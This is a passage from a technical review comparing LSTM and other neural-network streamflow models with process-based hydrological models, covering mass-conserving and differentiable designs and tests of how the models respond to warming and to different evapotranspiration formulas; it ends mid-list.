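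This is good evidence that a learned model need not break down when the climate turns drier, but much weaker evidence that the networks captured what had changed in the catchments. Each prediction used only six months of data, far too little to follow a decline lasting many years. The LSTM also had inputs that WAPABA lacked, including a measure of rainfall in excess of PET that Clark and colleagues calculated from daily data. That measure depends partly on whether the month's rain fell in a few storms or in many light showers. And the scores cover the whole continent and the wetter years after the drought, so they don't isolate the drought.

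*Hapi* (Zhang, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026) covers many more gauges, but only forecasts of one to three days. It tests a transformer network, also called Hapi, against 2024 observations at 3,881 US gauges. The network's median NSE was higher at every forecast length than that of the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), which relies on a process-based model. But Hapi received a reconstruction of the actual weather for the days it was predicting, while a forecaster has to rely on predicted weather. Zhang and colleagues also trained Hapi on river flows simulated by GloFAS's process-based model, so they still needed a process-based model to build it.

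### The dispute over hydrological theory

Hydrologists disagree about what the networks' accuracy implies for their science. In 1987, Keith Beven argued that theories developed in the laboratory do not extend to whole catchments, and that hydrology would need a new theory for that scale. Nobody has found one. Beven later stressed the "uniqueness of place", the idea that different processes matter in different catchments. If that is right, catchments may have little in common for a general theory to describe.

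In *What Role Does Hydrological Science Play in the Age of Machine Learning?*, Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues (2021) argue that there is consistency across catchments and that hydrologists failed to find it. They cite an experiment in which an LSTM predicted flow in catchments absent from its training data. On average, it did better than traditional models calibrated on long flow records from those same catchments. Data from other places could not have helped this much if catchments had little in common. LSTMs also improve when trained on many catchments together, whereas process-based models get worse when one calibration is used for all of them.

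Nearing and colleagues conclude from this that the equations in traditional models limit how well those models predict. They reject the common view that these models fail on new data because they have too many parameters, noting that a neural network has thousands of times more and works better on new data.

The case that catchments share regularities is strong, but they can still differ in important ways. The EvoBench tests showed that a network trained on many rivers can predict much less accurately on an unfamiliar kind of river.

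The criticism of the equations is stronger than the evidence supports. In the 2019 comparison, mHM had a median NSE of 0.67 when modellers calibrated it to each catchment and 0.53 when they used one set of rules to derive its parameters from catchment attributes everywhere. The equations were the same both times, so the drop came from how the modellers set the parameters. The gap between 0.67 and the LSTM's 0.76 is better evidence that the equations lack something, although the network may also be better at compensating for errors in the weather data.

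Knowledge about how rivers work can also improve a learned model. Shams Eddin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space*, built a map of the river system into a learned model for Europe, so that information passes downstream. The model forecast flow substantially better than a version without the map, especially in places without gauges.

Critics also object that networks have no causal content, as when a network uses temperature as a proxy for potential evapotranspiration (PET). Nearing and colleagues reply that distrust of data-driven models is a matter of belief, while the models' better forecasts are a matter of fact. That is a fair answer for forecasts in familiar conditions, but not for forecasts in a changed climate, which can't yet be checked against observations. Calibrated conceptual models are open to much the same criticism, though,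 since calibration can hide errors in their equations.

Nearing and colleagues still see a role for theory. They want hydrologists to add physical principles to neural networks and measure whether the predictions improve. This requires people who know both fields, but Razavi, Elshorbagy and colleagues (2022) say machine learning in the environmental sciences has developed largely in "isolation" from process-based modelling.

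### Whether networks use the catchment attributes

If a network has learned general hydrology, it should use a catchment's attributes to work out how that catchment responds to rain. In the 2019 study, adding the attributes raised the median NSE for an average of eight networks from 0.64 to 0.76 and reduced the number of catchments with an NSE of 0 or less from 20 to 2.

The network could instead be memorizing how each river behaves, using the 27 attributes to identify catchments, since no two have quite the same set. In *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?*, Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz (2025) accept that networks with fixed attributes perform significantly better, but note that recent studies have challenged the usual interpretation. Hydrologists call a network "entity aware" if it takes account of how one catchment differs from another.

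Kratzert and colleagues tried to rule out memorization by adding random errors to the catchment attributes given to a trained, modified LSTM. Its median NSE declined smoothly as the errors grew, from 0.71 to 0.48 when they were as large as the natural differences between catchments. They argued that a network that had memorized each river would have failed abruptly. This is only moderate support, because the functions inside a network are smooth, so its performance might decline gradually even if it had memorized the rivers. At the largest errors, the network did worse than one trained without attributes, which had a median of 0.59. A user may therefore get worse predictions by supplying wrong attributes than by using a model that needs none.

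Good predictions in ungauged catchments are better evidence against memorization, but they don't show that the attributes were responsible, because the daily weather data already indicate whether a catchment is snowy or dry. A more direct check is to train one network with the attributes and another without them, then compare their predictions in catchments that neither was trained on.

In the 2019 study, the attributes that most influenced the network's predictions were mean precipitation and aridity (the ratio of PET to precipitation), followed by catchment area and elevation. Most soil and vegetation measures had little influence. Mean precipitation and aridity summarize the past climate, so they will go out of date as the climate changes.

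### Using warm catchments to predict cool ones

A network trained on many climates may not have to extrapolate as far as the record of a single river suggests. Wi and Steinschneider explain that the network can learn how catchments in warm regions respond to weather and apply this to cooler regions as they warm. Hydrologists call this trading space for time. The method draws on existing data that a conceptual model calibrated on one river lacks, but it depends on several assumptions.

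The network has to separate the effect of climate from everything else that differs between warm and cool places. Suppose cool catchments, averaging 6 °C, produce 500 mm of runoff a year, and warm ones, averaging 10 °C, produce 380 mm from the same rainfall. A network might learn that 4 °C of warming removes 120 mm of runoff. But if the warm catchments also have deeper soils, which account for 50 mm of the difference, warming alone would remove only 70 mm. The network can separate the two effects only if its training data include some warm catchments with shallow soils or cool ones with deep soils. It also needs accurate soil data, which are among the hardest data to obtain over large regions.

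The warm catchments must also resemble what colder catchments will become as they warm. A northern catchment that warms by 4 °C will not receive the sunshine of a southern one, so its combination of temperature and radiation may not exist anywhere today. Carbon dioxide concentration is also nearly the same everywhere at any one time, so no catchment can show how plants will use water when the concentration is much higher.

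Comparing places at one moment also gives little information about how a catchment responds while its climate is changing. Forests and soils in warm regions have had centuries to adjust to their climate, while a warming catchment may keep its old forest for decades. The Australian drought showed that a catchment's recent history can alter its response to rain.

Finally, the modeller has to decide how to handle the catchment attributes. Kratzert and colleagues call treating them as fixed a strong assumption, especially over long periods. If the modeller raises the temperatures but keeps the old aridity value, the network receives warm weather with a description of a cool catchment. If the modeller updates the aridity but not the vegetation, the combination may not resemble any catchment in the training data.

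In their warming experiments, Wi and Steinschneider found that training on more varied catchments made implausible responses less common but did not eliminate them. A network that can learn space-for-time relationships from many climates is therefore preferable to one trained on few, but it still needs testing. One useful check compares warm and cool years within the same catchment. If runoff differs much less between those years than it does between similarly warm and cool regions in the training data, something other than temperature probably explains part of the regional difference. The check can't detect the effects of slow changes in soil or forest, which take longer than a year.

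### Linear regression as a rival

Even where networks beat process-based models, something simpler may do as well. Nie, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking deep learning*, tried to predict terrestrial water storage, which is all the water in the soil, ground, snow, rivers and lakes, for 515 river basins around the world. They compared linear regression with an LSTM and a transformer. The networks trained on all the basins together, while each basin had its own regression. With twelve months of inputs, a regression had 60 terms:

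- 48 past values of precipitation, temperature, leaf area and surface soil moisture
- 11 terms for the month of the year
- 1 term for a steady trend

The regressions outperformed both networks when tested on 2016 to 2020.

This result does not carry over directly to runoff, where LSTMs have a much longer record of success. Storage usually changes more slowly than streamflow. The trend term may have helped in basins where people pump out groundwater year after year, but a trend that holds for five years can be badly wrong after fifty. Nie and colleagues also fitted the regressions to data up to 2015, but trained the networks on data up to 2012 and used the next three years only to decide when to stop training. The target storage values came from a land-surface model, partly corrected with satellite data in one version, so the test did not compare predictions with direct observations of storage.

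A regression takes little time to fit, and if a network cannot beat it on a user's own problem, the user has no good reason to accept the network's extra complexity.

### Which model to use for which job

The evidence favours a learned model for short-term forecasts and for ungauged rivers similar to those in the training data. Learned models can work even with a short record. Kratzert and colleagues suggested in 2018 that 15 years of daily data was about the minimum for an LSTM, but the small monthly networks in Australia did as well as WAPABA even with fewer than 250 observations. A user with little local data can also start from a network trained on many other catchments.

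A process-based model is the safer choice for someone who also needs estimates of soil moisture or evapotranspiration, unless a learned model has passed tests on those quantities. A process-based model is also easier to adapt to a known change that the record doesn't contain. An engineer can add a planned dam to its equations, but an LSTM would need examples of rivers with similar dams and data on how people operate those dams.

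Accuracy on the historical record cannot settle which kind of model to use for projections of a different climate. A planner can put both kinds through a differential split-sample test and keep the models that pass. If their projections then disagree, the answer depends on the model, and the planner should allow for the whole range. If they agree, they may still both be wrong. In the Australian test, the LSTM and WAPABA tended to misjudge the mean flow of the same catchments, even though they are very different models.

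## Building physical laws into a learned model

A standard LSTM usually predicts runoff more accurately than a process-based model, but its equations allow a river to carry more water than fell on its catchment and don't tie evapotranspiration to the available energy. Modellers can add these physical constraints in several ways. The loosest is to give the network a process-based model's output as an extra input, and the strictest is to have the network set the parameters of a process-based model, which then calculates the runoff.

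| Design | Inputs | Outputs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-based output as an extra input | Weather, catchment attributes, simulated runoff | Runoff | None |
| Process-based output as an extra target | Weather, catchment attributes | Runoff and the simulated variable | None |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | Precipitation as water; other weather and attributes as controls | Runoff, stored water, losses | Precipitation = runoff + losses + change in storage |
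| Mass-conserving LSTM with a PET limit | The same, including PET | The same | Also, losses never exceed PET |
| Differentiable model | Weather, catchment attributes | Runoff, snow, soil moisture, groundwater, evapotranspiration | Every store obeys the process-based model's equations |

### Adding a process-based model's output

In *Better continental-scale streamflow predictions for Australia*, Shokri, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested the lightest option in 218 catchments. They trained one LSTM on rainfall, PET and fixed catchment attributes, and another on the same data plus runoff from AWRA-L, the water-balance model of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. AWRA-L does not simulate the time water takes to travel down a river, and its developers calibrated it to the whole continent at once. So its runoff can be mistimed or biased at a particular gauge, but a network can learn to correct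 both errors.

The LSTM that received AWRA-L's runoff did better than the other LSTM in years held back from training, especially after further training on local flow data. The two did about equally well in catchments held back from training. One likely reason is that AWRA-L's errors differ between catchments, so a correction learned in one may not suit another.

In *QDeepGR4J*, Kapoor and Chandra (2025) instead give a neural network part of another model's internal calculation. They calibrate GR4J, simulate its soil-moisture store, and feed the results to the network along with weather data.

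A modeller can also train the network to predict both the observed runoff and the process-based model's output, as Wi and Steinschneider did in an earlier study. This pushes the network's memory towards physically meaningful quantities, and the modeller no longer needs the process-based model after training.

Neither method guarantees that the network's predictions will obey physical laws. The network may learn to give the extra input almost no weight, and its corrected runoff may violate the water balance even if the simulated runoff obeys it. In Wi and Steinschneider's earlier warming tests, the benefit of the extra input depended on which process-based model supplied it.

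### The mass-conserving LSTM

*MC-LSTM* (Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021) redesigned the network so that it cannot create or destroy water. Precipitation enters its memory in millimetres and stays there until the network releases it. The other inputs, such as temperature and catchment attributes, only control the gates that move the water.

Let *x* be the day's precipitation and *c* the list of water amounts in the memory cells. Each day the network calculates

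*m*ₜ = *R*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*x*ₜ

*h*ₜ = *o*ₜ ⊙ *m*ₜ

*c*ₜ = (1 − *o*ₜ) ⊙ *m*ₜ

The input gate *i* divides the rain among the cells, and the table *R* moves stored water between cells. The output gate *o* sets the fraction of each cell's water that leaves as outflow *h*. Training can change all three, but the entries of *i* always add up to 1, as do those in each column of *R*, because a function called softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares of a whole.

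Some rain evaporates, so the modeller reserves at least one "trash cell", whose released water does not count as runoff. Here is an invented day with 10 mm of rain and three cells:

| Water in mm | Cell A | Cell B | Trash cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored the day before | 60 | 34 | 0 | 94 |
| After *R* moves 3 mm from A to B and 3 mm to the trash cell | 54 | 37 | 3 | 94 |
| After *i* divides the rain 60:30:10 | 60 | 40 | 4 | 104 |
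| Released, with *o* at 5%, 5% and 100% | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Left in storage | 57 | 38 | 0 | 95 |

The river receives 5 mm, the trash cell removes 4 mm and 95 mm stays in storage, which accounts for all 104 mm. Hoedt and colleagues proved that this balance holds over any number of days, so total runoff can never exceed the precipitation plus the water stored at the start. The cells can also have a physical meaning. In one catchment, the water in four of them rose and fell with the snowpack calculated by an established snow model, although the network had received no snow data.

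The guarantee does not limit how much water the trash cell can remove, so the cell can remove far more than could evaporate. The guarantee also covers only one run of the network. Wi and Steinschneider predict each day's runoff from a separate run over the preceding 365 days, so the balance leaves out any rain that fell earlier.

### Limiting losses to PET

Wi and Steinschneider put a limit on the trash cell. If it releases more water than the day's potential evapotranspiration (PET), the excess goes back to the river:

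runoff = water from the other cells + max(0, water from the trash cell − PET)

In the hypothetical example above, the trash cell released 4 mm. If PET was 2.5 mm that day, the remaining 1.5 mm returns to the river, raising runoff from 5 to 6.5 mm.

The PET limit reduced accuracy only slightly in the Great Lakes catchments. At sites not used in training, the standard LSTM, the mass-conserving LSTM and the version with the PET limit all had a median KGE above 0.71. Three process-based models that used parameters from neighbouring catchments scored between 0.54 and 0.58. The standard LSTM had the best NSE, and the version with the PET limit had the smallest bias in total runoff.

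The limit made a bigger difference to evapotranspiration, which none of the models was trained on. Wi and Steinschneider compared the trash cell's losses with GLEAM, a satellite-based estimate. Without the limit, the median KGE was between 0.53 and 0.57, and some daily losses were two to five times GLEAM's value. With the limit, the network did about as well as the two best process-based models, which scored 0.79 to 0.80. This comparison somewhat favours the limit, because GLEAM calculates evapotranspiration from PET using the same Priestley–Taylor method that supplied the limit. The limit also brought the network's response to warming closer to that of the process-based models.

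The PET limit assumes that water leaves a catchment only through the river or by evapotranspiration. Wi and Steinschneider consider this reasonable for the gently sloping, fairly humid catchments they studied, all larger than 200 square kilometres. Where a city pumps water out of the catchment or groundwater flows out of it, the limit would make the model count that water as river flow.

### Letting a network set a model's parameters

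In *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022) kept the stores and flows of the conceptual model HBV and trained an LSTM to supply its parameters. They call such models differentiable because a computer can calculate how a small change in any parameter would alter the runoff, which lets it train both parts together.

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation to extreme events*, describe one version in detail. It works as follows:

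1. The LSTM reads the weather and the catchment attributes and produces 210 values for each day.
2. Sixteen parallel copies of HBV receive 13 values each, which makes 208. The last two values control routing, the delay as water travels down the river.
3. Each copy passes the day's water through four stores and calculates its own runoff.
4. The computer averages the 16 runoffs and uses the routing parameters to spread the result over the following days.
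5. During training, the computer compares the result with the observed flow and adjusts the LSTM's weights.

The LSTM learns to produce useful parameter values from the errors in runoff alone, without correct values to copy. Each training run covers 730 days, and the first 365 are used only to fill the water stores to realistic levels.

The 16 copies allow parts of a catchment to drain quickly and others slowly. In each copy, only two of the 13 parameters change from day to day (32 across all copies), and the other 11 stay fixed for each catchment. One of the two determines how much water passes through soil of a given wetness, and the other determines how steeply evapotranspiration falls as the soil dries. In a Swiss application, *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) gave PET directly to HBV, so the LSTM could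 not replace it with a relation of its own.

HBV's equations still apply whatever parameters the LSTM produces, so the combined model conserves water. It also gives values for snow, soil moisture, groundwater and evapotranspiration, although it was trained only on river flow.

### How an error passes back through a bucket

Training an LSTM requires the gradient, the rate at which the error would change with each weight. In a differentiable model, the computer has to calculate that gradient through the bucket equations.

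The leaking bucket from earlier held 100 mm on the first day and 93 mm on the second. With *k* at 0.05, it released 4.65 mm on the second day. Suppose the gauge recorded 5 mm. A higher *k* would release a larger share of the 93 mm, but it would also have drained more water the day before. Together, the two effects give

change in second-day runoff per unit of *k* = 93 − 0.05 × 100 = 88

so raising *k* by 0.001 adds 0.088 mm. The squared error changes at a rate of

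2 × (4.65 − 5) × 88 = −61.6

The minus sign means that a higher *k* would reduce the error. If raising one of the LSTM's weights by 0.01 would raise *k* by 0.0002, then *k* changes at a rate of 0.02 per unit of weight. The error therefore changes at a rate of −61.6 × 0.02, or about −1.2, per unit of weight, so training raises the weight slightly. Software repeats this multiplication for every weight and across hundreds of days.

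The method works because the bucket equations consist of additions, multiplications and powers, which all pass on the effect of a small change. Thresholds can block that effect. When it is too cold for snow to melt, for instance, a small change in the melt rate has no effect on runoff, so the LSTM learns nothing about the melt rate from those days. A model built on abrupt yes-or-no rules may need smoother equations before anyone can train it this way. Wi and Steinschneider note that this limits the choice of process-based models.

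### The price in historical accuracy

Constraints usually lower a model's score on past records slightly. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, measured how much mass conservation lowers the score using two US weather datasets, Daymet and NLDAS. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket*, built a differentiable model for Great Britain from SHM, a conceptual model similar to HBV. The table gives median NSE values.

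| Test | LSTM | Constrained network | Process-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoedt and colleagues, 447 US catchments | 0.763 | 0.744 (mass-conserving) | 0.676 (HBV) |
| Frame and colleagues, 530 US catchments, Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 (mass-conserving) | 0.65 (Sacramento) |
| Frame and colleagues, 530 US catchments, NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 (mass-conserving) | 0.67 (Sacramento) |
| Feng and colleagues, 671 US catchments | 0.748 | 0.732 (differentiable) | – |
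| Acuña Espinoza and colleagues in 2024, 669 British catchments | 0.87 | 0.84 (differentiable) | 0.76 (SHM) |
| Acuña Espinoza and colleagues in 2025, 531 US catchments | 0.75 | 0.71 (differentiable) | 0.64 (HBV) |

The constrained networks scored between 0 and 0.04 lower than the standard LSTM and kept most of the LSTM's lead over the process-based models. On some measures they did better than the LSTM. Hoedt and colleagues' mass-conserving network underestimated the highest 2% of flows by 14.7%, compared with 15.7% for the LSTM, and was less biased in low flows. In the 2025 test, which excluded the years with the largest floods from training, the differentiable model had slightly smaller errors than the LSTM in the most extreme cases.

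But medians don't show the worst failures. In Great Britain, the differentiable model had an NSE below zero in 44 catchments, compared with 3 for the LSTM. Wi and Steinschneider cite two 2023 studies led by Dapeng Feng. In one, differentiable models performed about as well as LSTMs. In the other, a global evaluation, they did worse in cold regions, arid regions and catchments with a strong human influence, because HBV's structure did not suit those places.

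The accuracy gap may also depend on which equations a modeller chooses. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) presents a process-based model that matches the accuracy of deep learning on three continents. If that result holds widely, it would weaken the case that physical equations necessarily reduce accuracy.

### When the rainfall data are wrong

Building a conservation law into a network can greatly improve extrapolation if the data obey the law exactly. Hoedt and colleagues trained an LSTM and a mass-conserving version of it to add two marked numbers in a list of 100. On lists of that length, the mean squared error was 0.008 for the LSTM and 0.004 for the mass-conserving version. On lists of 1,000 numbers, the errors were 0.727 and 0.009.

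Water obeys the law just as strictly, but measurements of it do not. Rain gauges miss some precipitation, particularly snow in strong wind. Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 mm a year, of which 600 mm becomes runoff and 400 mm evaporates, but the gauges record only 900 mm. A model that conserves mass can match the river only by getting evapotranspiration wrong:

900 mm = 600 mm + 300 mm

If warming then raises evapotranspiration by 10%, the river loses 40 mm, but the model predicts a loss of 30 mm. If the gauges recorded only 550 mm of rain, the model could not match the river's 600 mm of runoff. A standard LSTM could, because it can learn to predict more runoff than the recorded rain.

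Errors like these probably explain many of the British failures. Of the 44 catchments where the differentiable model scored below zero, 37 were also among the worst for SHM on its own, which suggests a problem with the input data.

In 2020, Beven proposed that this might be why networks outperform process-based models in general. Frame and colleagues tested the idea by comparing weather datasets. Daymet has higher precipitation values than NLDAS in the eastern United States. They are probably too high, because the Sacramento model overestimated river flow there when it used Daymet. The LSTM was still more accurate with Daymet than with NLDAS, which means it had learned to correct for the bias.

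With Daymet data, the mass-conserving LSTM lost only 0.01 of the standard LSTM's 0.12 lead in NSE over the Sacramento model. If Beven's proposal that networks benefit from not having to conserve mass explained most of their advantage, the mass-conserving LSTM should have done about as badly as the Sacramento model. Frame and colleagues conclude that most of the lead comes from weaknesses in the traditional equations.

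They also conclude that conservation laws generally harm prediction, but their evidence is weaker here. With NLDAS, the mass-conserving network had the higher KGE in 282 catchments and the LSTM in 249. The experiment was also an easy test of the constraint, because the known bias was a surplus of rain. The network can remove surplus rain through its trash cell, but it cannot add rain that the gauges missed.

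An unconstrained network's correction can fail too, because it depends on the gauges and weather of the training years. If gauges miss more snow than rain, their error will shrink as rain replaces snow in a warmer climate, but the network may keep correcting for the earlier, larger error.

A modeller can instead add an explicit term for unmeasured gains and losses of water. One of GR4J's four parameters does this for groundwater that crosses the catchment boundary. Because the term is explicit, a hydrologist can check whether the size of the correction is plausible. For some purposes, a model must conserve water strictly, even if that lowers its score. Frame and colleagues point out that small unexplained losses could eventually remove all the water from a long simulation of the global climate.

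### How daily parameters can hide a wrong structure

In a differentiable model, the LSTM can also compensate for faults in the physical equations. Suppose a bucket model with no snow store holds 100 mm of water, and the real river carries 2 mm a day during a frost and 20 mm a day during a thaw. An LSTM that takes temperature as an input can set *k*, the fraction of stored water released each day, to 0.02 in the frost and about 0.20 in the thaw. The runoff is then right, but the model is storing snow as though it were soil water.

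Feng and colleagues warned of this risk when they introduced their model. In 2024, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues measured it by replacing SHM with two worse models. One was a single bucket, and the other was deliberately unrealistic, with water passing through the slow underground stores before it reached the soil. They calibrated each model with fixed parameters, then let an LSTM change the parameters every day.

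| Physical part | Median NSE, fixed parameters | Median NSE, parameters set daily by an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Nonsense model | 0.51 | 0.80 |

When an LSTM controlled each model, the single bucket did slightly better than SHM, and even the nonsense model beat the ordinary calibrated SHM in 60% of catchments. The results were similar in 60 catchments with little human influence, so dams and water withdrawals don't explain them. A high runoff score is therefore no evidence that the physical part is right.

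This matters most when the climate changes. The LSTM learns the relation between the weather and the parameters from past data, and that relation can fail in unfamiliar conditions, just as an ordinary LSTM can. The physical part constrains the predictions only through its equations and parameter limits. The limits on the single bucket, for example, allowed the LSTM to multiply evapotranspiration by up to 1.5.

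A modeller can look for compensation by plotting the parameters over time. In one British catchment, the parameters followed the seasons, which is plausible because wet and dry soils conduct water differently. In another, most of them varied erratically from day to day, and the LSTM had raised the NSE from 0.73 to 0.90, about four times the gain in the first catchment. A large gain together with erratic parameters suggests that the LSTM is compensating for a missing process.

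Another check is to compare the model's internal stores with independent data, but the choice of data matters. SHM with an LSTM simulated soil moisture that had a median correlation of 0.86 with ERA5-Land, a reconstruction that combines weather observations with a land model. The bad models did almost as well, with 0.82 for the single bucket and 0.85 for the nonsense model, because soil moisture follows recent rain and evapotranspiration so closely that almost any model gets it roughly right.

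A modeller can also estimate soil moisture without a differentiable model. In a 2022 study, Lees and colleagues trained a simple additional model to estimate it from an ordinary LSTM's memory and reached a correlation of 0.90. Their method needs some soil-moisture data for training, which a differentiable model can do without.

Defenders of differentiable models can point out that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues let every parameter of SHM change daily, whereas Feng and colleagues' version changes only two in each copy of HBV and gets much of its flexibility from having 16 copies. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues agree that a richer physical model leaves the LSTM less to compensate for, but they add that a model with enough stores and adjustable flows comes to resemble an LSTM anyway. They also found that the soil moisture in SHM hardly changed when the LSTM set its parameters, with a median correlation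 of 0.96 between the two versions. A sound structure can therefore survive the combination, although we can't tell from the runoff score whether it has.

*Physics-Informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events* (2026) reports that letting more parameters change daily improved predictions of extremes, did no harm in new catchments and had little effect on variables the model was not trained on. This is good evidence that extra flexibility need not disrupt a model's internal stores. It is weaker evidence that the stores are correct, because variables that are insensitive to the parameters may also be insensitive to errors in the model's structure. In *Differentiable modelling to unify machine learning and physical models for geosciences* (2023), Shen, Appling and colleagues advocate the approach but list verifying the physical significance of the outputs as work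 still to do. Groundwater levels during a long drought would be a harder test than soil moisture, because they depend on much more than recent weather.

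## Testing how a learned model responds to warming

Nobody can measure how much water today's rivers would carry in a climate 4 °C warmer, but a hydrologist can add 4 °C to the temperatures in the weather record, run the model again and check whether the change in runoff makes physical sense. This test can expose faults even in a model that scores well on observed runoff.

### Changing one input at a time

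Researchers call this a metamorphic test. The tester doesn't know the right answer but does know how the answer should change when one input changes. For warming, it works as follows:

1. Run the trained model on the historical weather to get a baseline.
2. Add a fixed amount, such as 4 °C, to every day's minimum and maximum temperature. Leave precipitation and sunshine as they were.
3. Recalculate any input that depends on temperature, such as potential evapotranspiration (PET).
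4. Run the model again and compare its runoff with the baseline.
5. Check the direction of the change first, then its size.

The expected direction of change in runoff follows from the water balance. Over many years storage changes little, so runoff is roughly precipitation minus evapotranspiration. If precipitation stays the same and warming increases evapotranspiration, runoff falls. For example, if a catchment receives 1,000 mm a year and loses 600 mm to evapotranspiration, 400 mm becomes runoff. A 5% rise in evapotranspiration, or 30 mm, reduces runoff to 370 mm, a drop of 7.5%.

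Catchments with glaciers are an exception, because melting ice adds water to the river until the ice runs out. In snowy catchments, the timing of runoff should change too. More winter precipitation falls as rain and the snow melts earlier, so winter runoff rises and summer runoff falls.

Accuracy on test data does not guarantee physically plausible predictions, which is the basic reason *Consistent with knowledge or consistent with observation?* gives for such tests. In an early example, *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021), researchers trained an LSTM on daily precipitation and temperature in a snowy catchment, checked its accuracy, and then fed it invented weather to see which relations it had learned.

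### More runoff from the same rain

In 2022, Wi and Steinschneider applied the warming test to 15 catchments that drain to California's Central Valley. In years held back from training, their LSTM had an average NSE of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the Sacramento model, the best of three process-based models. They then raised the input temperatures by 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C. All three process-based models predicted less total runoff in every catchment, but the LSTM predicted more in 6 of the 15. In the Feather River catchment, the process-based models predicted a drop in annual runoff of between 16 and 26 mm for each degree of warming, while the LSTM predicted a slight increase.

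The same kind of LSTM had done well in a differential split-sample test, with an average NSE of 0.79 when trained on the 15 coldest years and tested on the 10 warmest. But those years are a much milder test than 4 °C of warming.

Wi and Steinschneider thought it very unlikely that a seasonal shift in runoff could justify the LSTM's response to warming. Warming moves runoff from summer to winter, when little water evaporates, so more of it might reach the river. But several studies of observed flows link warming in the United States to less runoff from a given amount of precipitation. Losing snow also darkens the ground, which then absorbs more energy, so more water evaporates.

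Wi and Steinschneider repeated the test with an LSTM that other researchers had trained on 531 catchments across the United States. Predicted runoff rose with warming in only 27 of them (5%), all in the West. Of these, 17 had some permanent snow or ice, and in 9 it covered more than 1% of the catchment, so extra meltwater could explain a temporary increase there. But the 27 also included catchments in southern California and Arizona with little or no snow, where they could think of no physical cause for the increase.

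Training on more varied catchments probably helped, but the drop from 40% to 5% overstates how much. The two samples cover different places, and none of the eastern catchments had the problem. Five of the 531 catchments lie inside the Californian ones, and the national network still predicted more runoff in some of those five and less in others.

Wi and Steinschneider also tried to correct the Californian network with output from process-based models. Adding evapotranspiration from the Sacramento model as an input removed all six errors, but adding it from the other two models, HYMOD and VIC, made the errors more common. Training the network to predict evapotranspiration as well as runoff did not help. Predicted evapotranspiration rose with warming, as it should, but predicted runoff did not fall to match because no equation in the network linked the two.

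### Two estimates of evaporation

A model can get the direction right and the size badly wrong. To test the size, Wi and Steinschneider used two formulas for PET in their 2024 study of 212 Great Lakes catchments. The Hamon formula needs only temperature and the length of the day:

PET = 1.2 × 29.8 × *D* × *e* / (*T* + 273.2)

Here *T* is the day's mean temperature in °C, *D* is the number of daylight hours, and *e* is the vapour pressure of saturated air in kilopascals, which rises steeply with temperature. The Priestley–Taylor formula starts from the available energy. In simplified form:

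PET = 1.1 × *s* × *R* / 2.45

*R* is net radiation, the energy the surface gains from sunlight minus the heat it radiates away, in megajoules per square metre. Dividing *R* by 2.45 gives how many millimetres of water this energy could evaporate. The fraction *s* increases slowly with temperature.

On a summer day at 16 °C with 15 hours of daylight and 12 megajoules of net radiation, both formulas give 3.4 mm. If the temperature rises to 20 °C and the radiation stays the same, *s* goes from 0.64 to 0.69. The Priestley–Taylor estimate rises to 3.7 mm, and the Hamon estimate to 4.3 mm.

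The formulas agree about the past because warm days in the record tend to be sunny. Across the Great Lakes catchments, daily temperature had an average correlation of 0.94 with Hamon PET and 0.83 with Priestley–Taylor PET. After 4 °C of warming, Hamon PET was about 16% higher than Priestley–Taylor PET. Earlier studies had found that temperature-based formulas overestimate the effect of warming, so Wi and Steinschneider treated the energy-based Priestley–Taylor estimate as more realistic.

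They trained every model twice, once with each formula, and then warmed the weather by 4 °C. In a model that bases its water losses on PET, runoff should fall much less with the energy-based estimate. They compared the responses in the 141 catchments used for training, so that the difficulty of predicting flow in new places would not affect the result. The table gives the median fall in mean flow. The national LSTM does not take PET as an input, so it has only one figure, for Great Lakes catchments in its own dataset.

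| Model | With temperature-based PET | With energy-based PET |
|---|---|---|
| Three process-based models | 17–25% | 6–9% |
| LSTM | Almost the same as with energy-based PET | 20% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | Generally less than the process-based models | More than the process-based models |
| Mass-conserving LSTM with a PET limit | Close to the process-based models | Close to the process-based models |
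| National LSTM | 25% (no PET input) | 25% (no PET input) |

With the energy-based estimate, the runoff losses predicted by the process-based models shrank by about two-thirds, but those predicted by the LSTM hardly changed. On a river with 400 mm of annual runoff, the LSTM would predict a loss of 80 mm, while the process-based models would predict 24 to 36 mm. A planner who relied on the LSTM might build an unnecessary reservoir.

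Conserving mass was not enough to fix this, because the network's trash cell can still remove any amount of water. Limiting the trash cell to PET made the losses similar to those in the process-based models, but partly because the limit uses the same PET values that drive those models.

The test was less informative about other features of the flow. The networks predicted that low flows would fall by 15 to 25%, but some process-based models predicted a rise and others a fall. Seasonal timing is easier to judge, because warming should make snow melt earlier. All the models predicted earlier runoff, but the Great Lakes networks shifted it by about a week less than the process-based models did. The national LSTM's shift was closer to that of the process-based models, which suggests that it had learned more about snow from its more varied catchments.

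Wi and Steinschneider also updated the catchment attributes that describe the long-term climate, such as aridity and the share of precipitation that falls as snow. This made the Great Lakes networks worse. They now predicted more runoff in 15 to 40% of catchments, depending on the network and the PET formula. The national LSTM gave stable results either way. So a user of a regional network can't assume that more complete inputs will give a better projection.

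### Why the networks overestimated the loss

The national LSTM had learned from many catchments warmer than those around the Great Lakes, yet it overestimated the loss by even more than the regional one. To find out why, Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of US catchments whose average precipitation differed by no more than 1%. Where one catchment was 4 °C warmer than the other, it had on average:

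- about 20% less runoff
- about 20% more PET
- about 9% more solar radiation

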